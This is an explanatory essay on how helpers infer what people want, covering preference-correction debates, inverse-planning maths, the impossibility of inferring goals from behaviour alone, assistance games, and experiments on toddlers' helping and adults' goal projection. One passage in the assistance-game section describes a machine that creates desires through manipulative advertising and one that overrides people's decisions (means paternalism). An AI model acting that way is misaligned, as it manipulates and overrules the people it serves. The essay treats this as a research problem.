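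Every correction of people's stated wishes needs a standard of value, even when its author claims otherwise. The philosopher Richard Brandt proposed to find people's rational desires by having them reflect repeatedly on the facts, without evaluative language or the influence of other people's prestige. He expected this to remove aversions that people had learned from their culture without real experience, such as aversions to collecting rubbish or to marrying someone of another race or religion. Nussbaum replies that a child without cultural teaching might also lack a concern for the poor or a passion for justice, which Brandt had no wish to remove. She thinks he built his own liberal values into a procedure he called value-free.

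If a helper openly uses her own standard, as Khader and Nussbaum do, people can argue with her about it. She is projecting if she claims, without evidence, that the corrected wish is what the person wanted all along. She could avoid this by adopting what Infante and colleagues call regularisation. For example, a doctor may have to make a decision for an unconscious patient whose survey answers were inconsistent. She may adjust the answers to fit her model as long as she doesn't claim to have discovered his true preferences.

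### Asking in safety, widening the options and asking again later

The easiest way for helpers to avoid relying on their own standard is to ask people what they want when whoever threatens them isn't there. Nussbaum notes that women often speak very differently to people they trust than they do in the presence of oppression. A private conversation would reveal what Kuran's citizens want, provided they believe it is private. Privacy won't help someone who has internalized the threat, and the person asking may also pressure people. For example, villagers who hope for a well may tell a visiting aid worker that they have always wanted whatever he is offering.

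Adding options and watching what people do works better against sour grapes. If someone lowers the vine and the fox eats, he wanted grapes. The helper doesn't have to decide first which preference is genuine, and people who liked things as they were can carry on. But if the fox leaves the grapes alone, he may dislike them, or he may have grown too used to going without. An option can also exist only on paper, like a school place for a girl whose family can't spare her wages. And a new option may make an existing arrangement worse. If some women in a neighbourhood unveil, for example, wearing the veil may come to mean something different for the others.

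The remaining safeguard is to ask people afterwards whether they are glad. The women in Andhra Pradesh would not choose to return to their old lives, which counts strongly in favour of the programme, although the programme had also taught them some of the standards they judged it by. An endorsement can prove very little. Mary would have endorsed either plan, and Sunstein himself recalls the broken hero who loves Big Brother at the end of Orwell's *1984*.

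Later approval is better evidence if the person also wanted the change beforehand, as Ted did. It is also better evidence if the person has lived both ways and is free to go back.

Sometimes a person has no settled preference. In another of Sunstein's examples, Thomas agrees to an operation because his doctor dwells on what he would lose without it, and in a parallel world he refuses because she dwells on what he would lose by having it. Sunstein supposes he will be content either way. Sugden doubts the contentment would last, since Thomas might read a website with the opposite emphasis just before the operation and wish he had chosen differently. The doctor could present both sides before asking him. If he still wavers, she can recommend what she thinks is best for his health, but she shouldn't tell him it is what he really wants.

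## Mathematical models of inferring what someone wants

Helpers who can't ask people what they want, or who doubt the answer, have to work it out from what people do. Psychologists and computer scientists use a formula that separates the evidence in a person's behaviour from what the helper already assumed.

### Two chairs

A host shows a guest into a room with one chair at the window and another by the fire. The host loves the view, so she thinks there is an 80 per cent chance that he wants to look at it (goal A) and a 20 per cent chance that he wants to get warm (goal B). He sits by the fire, and she wonders whether to open the curtains or add a log.

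*Inverse planning* reasons backwards from an action to the goal behind it:

P(goal | action) ∝ P(goal) × P(action | goal)

The sign ∝ means "is proportional to". P(goal) is how likely the host thought the goal was before the guest sat down, and P(action | goal) is how likely someone with that goal would be to do what he did. Modellers usually assume that people are likelier to choose an action the better it serves their goal:

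P(action | goal) ∝ exp(β × value of the action for that goal)

Here exp(x) means e (about 2.72) raised to the power x, and β (beta) measures how closely a person's actions track their goals. When β = 0, the person chooses completely at random, and as β grows, they come closer to always choosing the best option (Zhi-Xuan, Carroll and colleagues, 2024, *Beyond Preferences in AI Alignment*).

Suppose a chair is worth 1 to the guest if it suits his goal and 0 if it doesn't. A guest who wants warmth is then exp(β) times as likely to sit by the fire as one who wants the view. The host started with odds of 4 to 1 that he wants the view, so after she sees him sit by the fire, her odds are 4 / exp(β) to 1.

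| β | How often guests take the chair that suits their goal | Host's belief that this guest wants the view |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | 50% | 80% |
| 1 | 73% | 60% |
| 1.39 | 80% | 50% |
| 3 | 95% | 17% |

A host is 80 per cent sure that her guest wants the view rather than warmth. If he picks the chair by the fire once, she changes her mind only if she thinks guests pick the right chair more than 80 per cent of the time. This requires β, which measures how reliably she expects guests to choose what they want, to be above ln 4, about 1.39. If she assumes that β is 0.1, he has to choose the fire on 14 evenings before she thinks warmth more likely. If she assumes that it is 0, even a thousand evenings make no difference, and she opens the curtains for him because she likes the view herself.

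The formula expresses the central argument that if people's behaviour has no connection with any goal, watching it can't show what they want, and a would-be helper has only her starting assumption. But β is the host's assumption about the guest, and it may be wrong. If he chose the fire on purpose and she puts it down to chance, she has ignored good evidence. A guest who picks chairs at random may still say that he is cold. Modellers can treat a remark as another choice with its own β, so the argument applies in full only when β is zero for everything a person says and does.

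### Reading a slip as a goal

A helper can also trust behaviour too much. Suppose the guest wants the view but sits by the fire because he hasn't noticed the other chair. If guests make such mistakes 27 per cent of the time, the right value of β is 1, and the host should still think he more likely wants the view. A host who sets β at 3 expects mistakes only 5 per cent of the time, so she becomes fairly sure that he wants warmth and builds up the fire.

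In *The Effect of Modeling Human Rationality Level on Learning Rewards*, Ghosal, Zurek and colleagues (2022) proved that a higher β makes an observer more confident, whether or not the person chose well. When the person makes a mistake, the probability the formula assigns to his action, given his true goal, falls exponentially as β rises. If he never makes mistakes, his true goal remains among the best explanations at any β. They concluded that an observer who can't measure β should guess low.

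Their argument assumes an observer who starts with no favourite among the possible goals, but the host has one. If she guesses low, she goes back to her initial 80 per cent. Caution about other people's mistakes is therefore safe only for a helper who starts with reasonably open beliefs, and a projecting helper does not.

Measuring β is better than assuming a value for it. Ghosal and colleagues gave simulated people a known goal and measured β from how well they pursued it. When the simulated people were very unreliable, a program that used the measured β inferred their goals far better than one that assumed β = 1. They also found that when people pursue their goals very badly, asking them to compare two options can reveal more about what they want than watching them perform a task.

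One number can't describe every kind of mistake. Someone who only looks one step ahead makes the same error repeatedly, and an observer who expects random errors will mistake the pattern for a goal. *Human irrationality* (2021) reports simulations in which this misreading made inferences about what people wanted much less accurate. Knowing roughly what kind of mistake people made was often enough to improve them a great deal.

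### Why behaviour alone cannot settle it

To measure β in this way, an observer has to know what someone wants on at least one occasion. *Occam's razor is insufficient to infer the preferences of irrational agents* (Armstrong and Mindermann, 2017) considers an observer who lacks this knowledge but knows exactly what the person would do in every situation.

A policy is a complete description of a person's behaviour. The observer has to explain it by two things she can't see, a reward function and a planner. The *reward function* assigns a number to each action in each situation, according to how much the person wants it. The *planner* turns the reward function into behaviour, and it contains all the person's good sense and all his biases. A planner and a reward function are compatible with the policy if together they produce it.

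Every reward function is compatible with every policy, given a strange enough planner. Armstrong and Mindermann describe three "degenerate" pairs that fit anybody:

- The person wants nothing, and his planner would produce the same behaviour whatever he wanted.
- He wants exactly what he does at every moment, and he is perfectly rational.
- He wants to avoid exactly what he does at every moment, and he is perfectly irrational.

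The second pair resembles an extreme version of Caplan's view of mental illness. This pair fits any behaviour, so its fit is not evidence for it. *Dynamic Discrete Choice and Inverse Reinforcement Learning* (2026), a review of work in economics and computer science, describes a similar method. If we set the value of each action to the logarithm of the probability that a person takes it, these values fit his behaviour perfectly and make it optimal.

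Preferring simple explanations doesn't rule out the degenerate ones. Armstrong and Mindermann measure simplicity by the length of the shortest computer program that describes the pair. Describing a degenerate pair takes only a few more instructions than describing the policy itself, so it is among the simplest explanations. A sensible explanation also has to include how strong each bias is, and why, for example, an irrelevant number affects what people will pay for chocolate more than what they will pay for wine. Armstrong and Mindermann argue that this makes sensible explanations longer, but they don't prove it, and they admit that program length depends on the programming language.

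Their point about opposites is harder to answer. Both parts of any sensible pair can be reversed, so that the person wants the opposite of what we thought and is as bad at getting it as we thought he was good. The reversed pair produces the same behaviour, and its program is hardly any longer. If the host set β at −1, she would be assuming that guests tend to choose the wrong chair. When the guest sat by the fire, her belief that he wanted the view would then rise to 92 per cent.

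Armstrong and Mindermann also give a less bizarre example, in which Alice plays poker against Bob. She has a full house, which beats anything Bob could have except four tens. That hand is very unlikely, but Bob has been betting with great confidence. Alice stays in. Perhaps she wants the money and has judged from the odds that Bob doesn't have the tens. Or perhaps she wants to flatter Bob by letting him win, and has concluded from his confidence that he does. Either goal would explain her action, even though the two are exact opposites in this hand. Similarly, Max may take his umbrella for either of two opposite reasons.

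We could watch Alice when she knows what cards Bob holds. Observing people in new situations removes some uncertainty, but Armstrong and Mindermann show that it may not be enough to determine how rational they are. We would still have to assume that Alice is trying to get what she wants.

More of the same evidence can't make up for a missing assumption either. *Provenance and Authorization in Autobiographical Language Models* (2026), which concerns models trained on records of a person's life, describes two possible worlds with identical records but different best ways to treat that person. Any method that relies on the records alone will choose wrongly at least half the time in one of the two worlds, however long the records are. A reliable statement from the person could resolve the ambiguity, but an observer has to assume that the statement is reliable before using it, because Armstrong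 and Mindermann's policy covers everything a person does, including what he says.

### Shared assumptions about people

People nevertheless infer one another's goals every day, and they often agree about what someone wants. Armstrong and Mindermann conclude that people must share assumptions that they didn't learn from observation, and call these "normative assumptions". These assumptions serve a similar purpose to Davidson's principle of charity.

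In *Anthropomorphisation vs value learning*, an online forum post, Armstrong suggests that evolution gave people a capacity to model one another's motives, which works because human minds are so alike. The same capacity leads people to see motives in the weather and the stock market. If it were weaker, people would make fewer of these mistakes but would misread each other more often.

A commenter replied that nobody needs a special capacity for this, because people learn what a doorknob is from a few examples and could learn what a motive is in the same way. Armstrong answered that doorknobs exist in the world, whereas goals are our interpretations of what people do. The commenter then described a new factory worker, who can learn what a "flooping" machine is by noticing what is happening each time a colleague uses the word. The commenter argued that aliens could likewise learn what "wants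 to take a walk" means from enough labelled examples, though they would be unsure about odd cases.

The commenter makes a good practical point, which they considered compatible with the impossibility result. A helper doesn't need a theory of rationality to learn that people who say they want a walk usually want one. But someone has to supply the labels, and that person already knows how to tell what people want, so the missing assumption still comes from outside the behaviour. This method also works best for ordinary cases, while helpers are most likely to need it for unusual ones.

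Zhi-Xuan and colleagues propose a different kind of assumption. Under what they call *resource rationality*, many apparent mistakes are sensible ways of using limited time and attention. For example, a man who takes his usual route through a traffic jam may have done so to avoid the effort of planning another. An observer who assumes this can look for a goal that makes sense of his behaviour given those limits, and has grounds to reject the idea that he was trying to be late. Armstrong and Mindermann had considered related ideas and thought them extremely difficult to put into practice. The assumption is still reasonable to make about people, but the observer can't derive it from their behaviour alone.

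### A helper who knows that she doesn't know

The models so far assume that the person being observed takes no notice of the observer. *Cooperative Inverse Reinforcement Learning* (Hadfield-Menell, Dragan and colleagues, 2016) describes a game, now usually called an *assistance game*, in which a person and a machine act together. Both receive the same reward, which depends on the person's goal, but only the person knows the goal. The machine starts with a range of possible goals and narrows it down by watching what the person does. The goal can take many forms. *AssistanceZero* (2025), a paper on solving such games at a larger scale, gives the example of a set of tests that software has to pass.

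The shared reward keeps the machine's aim separate from the person's. Someone who makes coffee every morning shows that she wants coffee. A machine that copied her goal would aim to have coffee itself, whereas the machine in an assistance game aims for her to have it.

It also gives the person a reason to make her goal clear. In one of their examples, a person makes two staples, two paperclips or one of each, and a robot then makes either 90 of one kind or 50 of each. Suppose a staple is worth 0.51 to her and a paperclip 0.49. If she considers only her own turn, she makes two staples, worth 1.02 instead of 1. But the robot then makes 90 staples, worth 45.9 to her, when 50 of each would have been worth 50. She does better to make one of each, giving up 0.02 on her own turn so that the robot can infer what she wants. An observer who thought she was only trying to make the best two items would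 misread her slightly.

Hadfield-Menell and colleagues also varied their own version of β in simulations of a robot that learned from a demonstration. The robot did best with an intermediate value. It learned nothing if it expected random behaviour, and if it expected perfect behaviour, many different goals would have led to the same demonstration.

*Corrigible Assistance in One Round* (Lazarski and Fernández Fisac, 2026) shows how serious this second problem can be. A person and a robot are building one of two shapes out of blocks, and each has one block left to place. The first shape needs a block on top and a block at the side, in either order. The second needs the side block next, then a different final block. The person wants the second shape, but the robot assigns an 80 per cent probability to the person wanting the first.

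She puts her block at the side. A perfectly rational person who wanted the second shape would certainly do this, and one who wanted the first would do it half the time. The robot's belief in the second shape rises from 20 per cent to only 33 per cent, so it finishes the first shape, which is the wrong one. If she puts her block on top instead, she has begun the wrong shape herself. If the robot starts out more than two-thirds sure of the wrong goal, nothing she does can correct it, however large a β it assumes.

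The robot can avoid this problem if it treats her move as a message. Someone who wanted the first shape could have removed all doubt by putting her block on top, so putting it on the side suggests that she wants the other shape. Earlier critics worried that such a robot would make mistakes when people aren't trying to send messages. Lazarski and Fernández Fisac reply that the robot at least responds more to what people do, which gives them more control over the result.

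People and assistants usually interact more than once. *Provably Optimal Learning Algorithms for Assistance Games* (Ananthakrishnan, Bedaywi and colleagues, 2026) gives the first efficient methods with a proven guarantee for repeated games. Over many rounds, the person and assistant earn on average at least about 63 per cent of what the best fixed pair of strategies would have earned. The paper also proves that no efficient method can guarantee a higher share, unless two classes of computing problem that most experts think are different turn out to be the same.

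The guarantee depends on generous conditions. The assistant must learn after each round how well things went for the person, and the person must follow a learning method too. Her preferences may change, but not in response to what the assistant does. The paper also proves basic limits on learning to help when preferences do respond to the interaction, as they may when a helper keeps offering someone the same thing.

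A machine may even do better by its own measure if it changes the person. Armstrong and Mindermann mention software that shows people manipulative advertisements and then concludes from their purchases that they really like the products. If the machine assigns even a small probability to the new desire being truly the person's own, and the desire is easy to satisfy, creating it may look worthwhile. A machine that has correctly inferred people's goals may still take decisions away from them because they pursue those goals badly, which is called means paternalism. The authors acknowledge that their mathematics cannot yet represent self-determination.

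### Preferences and the reasons behind them

All these models represent what someone wants as numbers attached to outcomes or actions. Zhi-Xuan and colleagues think this leaves out too much. A preference is only a ranking of one thing above another, and a helper who doesn't know the reason for it can't tell what the person would think of something new.

One proposal models a decision in three stages. People first judge the options by separate standards, such as beauty or health. They then weigh those judgements against each other as far as they can, and finally decide. Sometimes the weighing gives no answer. For example, a person may have to choose between staying in a democracy, where she risks severe poverty, and moving to a country where she would be secure but have no political freedom. She may prefer neither option without finding them equally good.

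If she has to choose anyway, she may choose one option on Monday and the other on Tuesday. *Why AI Safety Requires Uncertainty, Incomplete Preferences, and Non-Archimedean Utilities* (2025) shows that a fully rational person in this position looks just like someone who makes random errors. A helper who fitted β to her choices would get a low value, trust her behaviour less, and rely more on what he already believed, so he would end up projecting because her decision was hard.

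*A Theory of Appropriateness That Accounts for Norms of Rationality* (2026) goes further and treats rationality as a norm that people learn from those around them. It describes preferences as results of social life rather than fixed causes of behaviour. Its example is someone who prefers rock music at one time and electronic music later, which contradicts models that assume stable preferences. A modeller can easily let tastes change, as Ananthakrishnan and colleagues do, but would have more trouble answering the suggestion that there may have been no settled preference to find, as with Joe and his cake.

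Zhi-Xuan and colleagues still see a role for inferring preferences. They think a single scale of value works well enough for buying groceries or planning a trip, where people will trade quality against cost. For a general assistant, they propose a standard of good assistance that society would have to agree on. Such an assistant would admit that it is unsure what someone wants, and would help with a hard choice without pretending to know the answer. It would still have to learn each user's preferences, but the standard would govern how it used them.

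They also argue that many systems already follow such standards. Companies train chatbots partly on people's judgements of which of two answers is better, and describe this as learning human preferences. But the judges usually say which answer is more helpful or truthful, rather than which they want for themselves. *AI Value Alignment for Evolving Social Norms* (2026) takes up this criticism and adds that the judgements stay fixed once a company has collected them, while users and the world keep changing.

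A public standard limits what an assistant may do with its guesses, which is useful when the guesses are poor. But it doesn't tell the assistant whether this guest wants the view or the fire. An assistant that followed the standard perfectly without learning which he wanted would be polite, but it couldn't set out to help him with either.

### How people recognise help

Inverse planning may also describe how onlookers decide whether someone meant to help. *Helping and hindering as counterfactual difference-making* (Wu, Sridhar and Gerstenberg, 2026) tested this with short animations in which a red figure tries to reach a star before time runs out, and a blue figure can move a box into or out of Red's way. Its model infers Blue's intention by inverse planning, then simulates what would have happened to Red if Blue had not been there.

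In the first experiment, 200 people watched 30 animations. Separate groups of 50 judged what Blue intended, whether Red would have succeeded without Blue, how much effort Blue made, and how responsible Blue was for the outcome. Judgements of intention and of the difference Blue made together predicted the responsibility ratings with a correlation of 0.93. Intention alone predicted them almost as well (0.90), and the difference Blue made was less predictive (0.68). Still, people gave Blue less credit for Red's success when Blue cleared a path Red didn't need than when Blue cleared one Red did need.

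Under Bottazzi and Troquard's formula, Elgesem counts as helping his son even when the boy manages the spoon alone. Wu and colleagues' results suggest that onlookers would give Elgesem less credit in those cases, although the participants rated responsibility and not whether Blue had "helped".

In the second experiment, with 150 people, Blue could mislead Red. In one animation, Blue picks up a box as if to clear the way, then leaves it where it was, and Red has to turn back too late. Participants recognized the deception and held Blue responsible, even though Blue had changed only Red's expectations. Intention and difference together again predicted the average ratings best, at 0.92. But together they best fit the ratings of only 14 of the 50 people who rated responsibility. For the others, intention or difference alone fit better.

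Everyone in these experiments knew that Red wanted the star, so they had to work out only what Blue was trying to do. In the third experiment, 100 people judged a round in which Red failed, and half of them had also seen an earlier round with the same Blue. Those who had seen the earlier round held Red more responsible for the failure, giving an average rating of 73 out of 100, compared with 44 from the others. They blamed Red for not having learned whether Blue was a helper.

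## Experiments on reading and projecting goals

Helpers usually have to find out for themselves what the other person wants, unlike the people who watched Wu and colleagues' animations. Psychologists have tested how well helpers do this and how often they go by their own wishes instead. Toddlers are only beginning to tell other people's wishes from their own, and adults often fail to do so even though they can.

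### Toddlers and the toy out of reach

In 2006 Felix Warneken and Michael Tomasello reported how 24 children aged 18 months responded when an adult had trouble doing something. In one task he accidentally dropped a marker and strained to reach it, and in a comparison task he deliberately threw it on the floor. Nearly all the children helped him at least once. They tended to help when he seemed to be trying to get something, whereas a child who simply liked picking things up would have returned the marker in both tasks.

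*Children's early helping in action* (Hammond, 2014) dates the first help of this kind to about 14 months. *Goal attributions and instrumental helping at 14 and 24 months of age* (Hobbs and Spelke, 2015) describes a task in which an adult builds a stack of books and one falls off. Fourteen-month-olds who have watched him build the stack don't reliably put the book back, although they will hand an adult something he is reaching for.

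In a 1997 experiment by Betty Repacholi and Alison Gopnik, an adult showed which of two foods she liked and then asked for some. When she liked the food that the child disliked, 18-month-olds gave it to her anyway, while 14-month-olds gave her the food they liked themselves.

The younger children may not have assumed anything about the adult's tastes, even though they seem to be clear examples of projection. A child who can't yet connect a look of disgust with not wanting something has little basis for choosing except which food is nice. The older children's success is not very secure either, since later studies found that they easily lapse into offering their own favourite.

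Toddlers can also learn what someone likes from what she passes over. Hobbs and Spelke report an experiment by Ma and Xu (2011) in which an adult took six boring objects from a jar and later asked the child for something. If the jar had held only boring objects, her choices revealed no preference, and 22-month-olds gave her a more interesting object. If it had held mostly interesting objects, she had evidently picked out the boring ones, and the children gave her a boring one. Inverse planning uses the same reasoning. Children of 16 months did not reliably distinguish the two cases.

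Hobbs and Spelke wanted to know why children who seem to understand other people's reaching within months of birth are poor helpers a year later. They first confirmed that 14-month-olds understand reaching. Eighteen toddlers watched a woman reach repeatedly for one of two toys, a ball and a teddy bear. The toys then changed places. The toddlers looked longer when she reached for the other toy than when she reached for the same toy in its new position, so they had noticed which toy she wanted.

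In the second experiment, another 18 toddlers of the same age watched her reach for one object three times. Both objects then moved to the child's side of a platform, where she could neither see nor reach them, and she held out her hand and asked for help. The toddlers gave her something on 72 per cent of these trials, so they understood that she wanted help. But over four trials, they gave her on average her earlier target 1.28 times and the other object 1.61 times.

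Two-year-olds did better in the third experiment, giving the right toy an average of 2.78 times and the wrong one 1.56 times, though they weren't reliably right at their first attempt. In the fourth, the younger children watched the woman reach between 6 and 12 times, but still gave her the right toy only 1.83 times on average and the wrong one 1.28 times, a difference that could easily be chance. Their difficulty was therefore not simply that they had needed a longer look.

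In the fifth experiment, the woman could see both toys and strained towards one of them as she asked. This time the 36 toddlers, again about 14 months old, gave her that toy more often than the other. It made no difference whether she strained towards the toy she had always chosen before, as she did for half of them, or the one she had always ignored. Hobbs and Spelke conclude that children of this age help with what a person is doing now. Toddlers may not expect people's wants to last, or may not yet understand that helping means serving someone else's goal.

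These results come from toddlers who were willing to hand things over. Hobbs and Spelke excluded 19 others from the fifth experiment, 13 of them because they never gave the woman anything. Still, the pattern fits the difference between an attempt and a lasting goal. A 14-month-old could hand Max the umbrella he had just dropped, but could not help him based on having seen him take it every wet morning.

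### Helping someone who is mistaken

Helping someone is harder when they are going about things the wrong way. In *Eighteen-month-old infants show false belief understanding in an active helping paradigm* (Buttelmann, Carpenter and Tomasello, 2009), a man put a toy caterpillar in one of two boxes. While the child watched, an assistant moved it to the other box and locked both boxes. The man either watched this or was out of the room. He then tugged at the now-empty box where he had put the caterpillar, but couldn't open it.

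If he had missed the switch, he was presumably looking for the caterpillar, and a helpful child would get it from the other box. If he had seen the switch, he must have wanted the empty box open for some other reason. Most of the children acted accordingly:

| Age | Man missed the switch: child went to the box with the toy | Man saw the switch: child went to the box he was tugging at |
|---|---|---|
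| 2½ years | 10 of 12 | 9 of 12 |
| 18 months | 18 of 25 | 21 of 25 |
| 16 months | 20 of 25 | 14 of 25 |

Buttelmann and colleagues concluded that by 18 months children use a person's false belief to work out his goal. This was surprising because children usually can't say where a mistaken person will look for something until they are about four.

Priewasser, Rafetseder and colleagues (2018), in *Helping as an early indicator of a theory of mind*, thought the children might have helped the man without any idea of what he believed. When he missed the switch, he had been playing happily with the caterpillar, had left only to fetch his keys, and was tricked, which suggests that he would come back for his toy. When he saw the switch, he sat by while other people handled the toy, so he may have lost interest in it. A child could notice these differences and think it would be good for him to have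 the caterpillar in the first case and to get the box open in the second. This explanation follows Roessler and Perner's account of toddlers as helpers who see what is good about an action. Perner, Priewasser and Roessler (2018), in *The practical other*, apply the same approach to how people ordinarily understand one another.

To test the idea, Priewasser and colleagues added a third box that had never held the toy, and ran the experiment with 54 children. In the crucial version, the man did not see the switch and then tugged at the third box, where he had no reason to think the toy was. The researchers argued that children should help him open that box if they infer his goal from his beliefs, but fetch the toy if they already expect him to want it. Most of the children fetched the toy.

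The philosopher Pierre Jacob was not convinced. In the Cognition and Culture article *Can teleology explain why very young children help a mistaken agent?*, he suggests that children may be baffled when the man tugs at a box he has never used, and may then give him the caterpillar because they know he wants it and is wrong about where it is. He also asks how a child could see that the man had gone to the wrong box without knowing what he believed. Priewasser and colleagues replied below the article that a child who expects the man to want the caterpillar need only see that it isn't in the box he is tugging at.

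Their reply answers the second objection. The first still stands, so the third-box result doesn't prove that toddlers ignore beliefs. But Buttelmann and colleagues had meant to show that toddlers *use* beliefs, which required a result that children could not have produced in a simpler way. On either account, the children have some grasp of what the man wants. They can correct his mistake because they know where the toy is, much as a guest who smells petrol can help a man who wants gin.

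The original numbers also make the result look firmer than it is. Priewasser and colleagues repeated the two-box task with 28 children and found a difference in the same direction, but they acknowledge that their data don't clearly favor an effect over no effect. *Actions do not speak louder than words*, a 2020 study, describes the finding as at least partly replicable and notes that the task may measure an understanding of goals rather than beliefs.

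Related findings have replicated less well. An earlier experiment had suggested that two-year-olds look in advance to where a mistaken person will search. Kampis, Kármán and colleagues (2021), in *A two-lab direct replication attempt of Southgate, Senju and Csibra (2007)*, tested 160 children with the original materials and found no sign that they anticipated the person's actions. Another well-known result was that babies prefer a character who helps to one who hinders. In Schlingloff, Csibra and Tatone (2020), *Do 15-month-old infants prefer helpers?*, only 16 of 32 infants reached for the helper.

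Children may come to understand helping later than these early experiments suggested. Schlingloff-Nemecz, Pomiechowska and colleagues (2025), in *Young Children’s Understanding of Helping as Increasing Another Agent’s Utility*, showed 12-month-olds a cartoon character who opened doors so that another could reach a strawberry by a shorter route. The infants were surprised when the character who wanted the strawberry took a needless detour, and looked for 17 seconds on average instead of 10. But they looked about equally long whether the helper cleared her path or moved an obstacle that wasn't in anybody's way. They understood that she wanted the strawberry, but apparently didn't expect the other character to help her get it.

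By age three, children in the same study could point out which of two characters had really helped. But when the children themselves helped, they did not choose the obstacle whose removal would save the other character the most effort. So the gap Hobbs and Spelke found at 14 months, between recognizing someone's goal and helping them achieve it well, hasn't entirely closed two years later.

Three-year-olds can look past a request to the reason for it. In Alia Martin and Kristina Olson's *When Kids Know Better* (2013), children overrode an adult's request for an object that didn't suit her purpose. For instance, if she wanted to pour water and asked for a cracked cup, they tended to give her an intact one. They were more willing to hand over the cracked cup when the damage didn't matter for what she was doing. This is a small case of means paternalism. The children weren't projecting a goal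 onto the adult, because she had made her purpose plain.

### Students who were told to win

Adults tend to start from their own position, even though they can remember what someone reached for last week and know that other people may be mistaken. *The Projection of Implicit and Explicit Goals* (Kawada, Oettingen and colleagues, 2004) describes an experiment by Boaz Keysar and others in which two people sit on either side of a set of shelves. One can see three candles, and the other, who gives the instructions, can see only the larger two. When told to move "the small candle", people first look at the smallest, although they know that the speaker can't see it, and then correct themselves.

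Kawada and colleagues tested whether people do the same with goals. Earlier research had found that students who think intelligence is fixed tend to want to show how able they are, while those who think it can grow tend to want to learn. In their first experiment, 37 students read about characters who had to choose between learning something and finding out how well they had done. Students who thought intelligence could grow rated the characters 4.78 on average, and the others rated them 4.20, on a scale from 1 to 7 where higher numbers meant a stronger wish to learn.

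This could be projection, but nobody measured what the students themselves wanted at the time. A student might also expect other people to practise because she believes that practice makes people cleverer.

In the second experiment, Kawada and colleagues supplied the goal. Some students heard instructions to beat everyone else and be "a champion". A second group unscrambled sentences, some containing words such as "win" and "dominate", which were meant to prime the goal without the students noticing. A third group unscrambled neutral sentences. All the students then predicted how two characters, Glenn and Bob, would play five rounds of a card game for extra marks.

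In each round, both players put down a blue or a red card. If both play blue, they get 5 points each, and if both play red, they get 1 each. If they play different cards, the player with red gets 10 and the other gets nothing, so red is the competitive card. Out of ten moves, the students given neutral sentences expected 4.75 reds, those given competitive sentences expected 6.56, and those who had heard the instructions expected 6.28.

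These differences are sizeable, but they come from only 50 students. They may also have another explanation. Red earns more than blue whatever the other player does, and students thinking about winning may have studied the rules harder and realized that a sensible player would choose red. The result with the scrambled sentences also needs more caution than it seemed to in 2004, because other researchers have since failed to reproduce several well-known priming effects. This concern doesn't apply to the students who received instructions.

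The third experiment, with 116 students, tested whether people stop projecting a goal once they have reached it. After receiving the goal to compete, either openly or through words flashed too briefly to read, they played a word game against an invented partner. Half learned that they had won and half that they had lost. They then predicted Glenn's and Bob's moves:

| | Red moves expected after losing | Red moves expected after winning |
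|---|---|---|
| Goal primed by flashed words | 6.36 | 4.39 |
| Goal given in instructions | 6.48 | 4.57 |
| No goal given | 4.94 | 4.33 |

Kawada and colleagues conclude from this that the students projected a goal and not a belief that people are competitive by nature, since such a belief should have persisted after a victory. The averages match their prediction. But losing made everyone expect somewhat more competition, and the standard test did not clearly show a stronger effect in students who had a goal (p = 0.47). A comparison planned in advance, between the two groups that had a goal and lost and the other four groups, did support their prediction. The idea that people project unfulfilled goals rather than fulfilled ones is therefore plausible, but this experiment gives it only moderate support.

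### Strangers at the cinema, the station and the supermarket

Ahn, Oettingen and Gollwitzer (2015), in *Goal projection in public places*, asked people about real strangers standing near them, rather than fictional characters like Glenn and Bob. At a cinema showing ten films, 90 people said which film they had come to see and how badly they wanted to see it. They then guessed which film the first person in the ticket queue had come for. Thirty-three of them (37 per cent) named their own film. Each extra point of eagerness on a five-point scale raised the odds of this by about half, though the result was only borderline statistically significant.

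Some films are more popular than others, so 37 per cent may be less excessive than it sounds with ten films to choose from. If half the audience had come for one film and the rest had split evenly among the other nine, there would have been about a 28 per cent chance that any two people had come for the same film. Ahn and colleagues did not ask the person in the queue which film they had come for, so nobody knows how many guesses were wrong.

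At a railway station, 43 commuters judged how likely it was that someone waiting nearby was going to the same place as them. Commuters who were in a hurry and would have minded missing their train thought this more likely when the stranger seemed more similar to them. Similarity made no difference to the guesses of commuters who cared less about catching their train. The paper links this to earlier work by Daniel Ames, who found that people tend to project onto those they see as similar and to stereotype those they see as different. A helper who stops projecting onto someone unlike her may therefore be stereotyping them instead.

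The supermarket study had 39 shoppers, 18 on their way in and 21 on their way out. Each named the main thing they had come for, such as milk or lettuce, and estimated the chance that another shopper would buy it too. Committed shoppers on their way in gave higher estimates for strangers they thought similar to themselves, but those on their way out did not.

The evidence that projection fades once people have what they wanted is thin. The average estimate was 23 per cent among shoppers going in and 32 per cent among those coming out, so shoppers who had finished did not project less overall. The way commitment and similarity worked together did change, but the two groups had only about twenty people each. It would take a much larger study to show that getting what they came for makes people better judges of what others need.

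### Advice for Tom

In *Goal projection and giving help*, Oettingen, Ahn and colleagues (2014) tested whether people also help others towards goals they have merely projected onto them. In the first of three studies, 115 students solved anagrams with instructions to be creative, then wrote down strategies for schoolchildren who would attempt the same puzzles. Students who were told that the children's goal was unknown offered 5.03 strategies on average, compared with 4.95 from those told that the children also had to be creative and 3.68 from those told that the children only had to find as many words as possible. So students who didn't know the children's goal helped as if the children shared their own goal of being creative.

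Perhaps finding words just seemed an easier task that called for less advice. The second study dealt with this by adding students who had no particular goal themselves. The 124 participants wrote to Tom, a student about to start at their university. Most had first unscrambled sentences containing words about achievement. The results were:

| Writer's goal | What the writer heard about Tom | Share of advice that was academic | Quality of academic advice (1 to 4) |
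|---|---|---|---|
| Achievement | Goal unknown | 18.6% | 2.26 |
| Achievement | Wants to succeed academically | 18.5% | 2.66 |
| Achievement | Wants to socialise | 5.7% | 1.66 |
| None given | Goal unknown | 9.4% | 1.54 |

When writers knew nothing about Tom's goal, those with achievement on their minds gave him about twice as much academic advice as those without. They also recognised words such as "succeed" faster after seeing his name flash on a screen, which suggests that they had linked the goal to him and weren't just thinking about academic work in general. When they knew that he wanted to make friends, they cut the academic advice to a third. Encouragingly, one line about what Tom wanted was enough to stop them projecting their own goal onto him.

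The paper's title and its references to better help need careful reading, though, because raters scored the advice for how detailed and thorough it was, and nobody could check whether it was what Tom wanted. Oettingen and colleagues acknowledge this and warn that help based on projection may miss the person's real goal. Their third study, with 78 students, illustrates the risk. Writers primed with achievement again gave more and better academic advice, but their advice about making friends was less helpful than the other writers' (2.96 against 3.31), so they would have helped Tom less if he was lonely.

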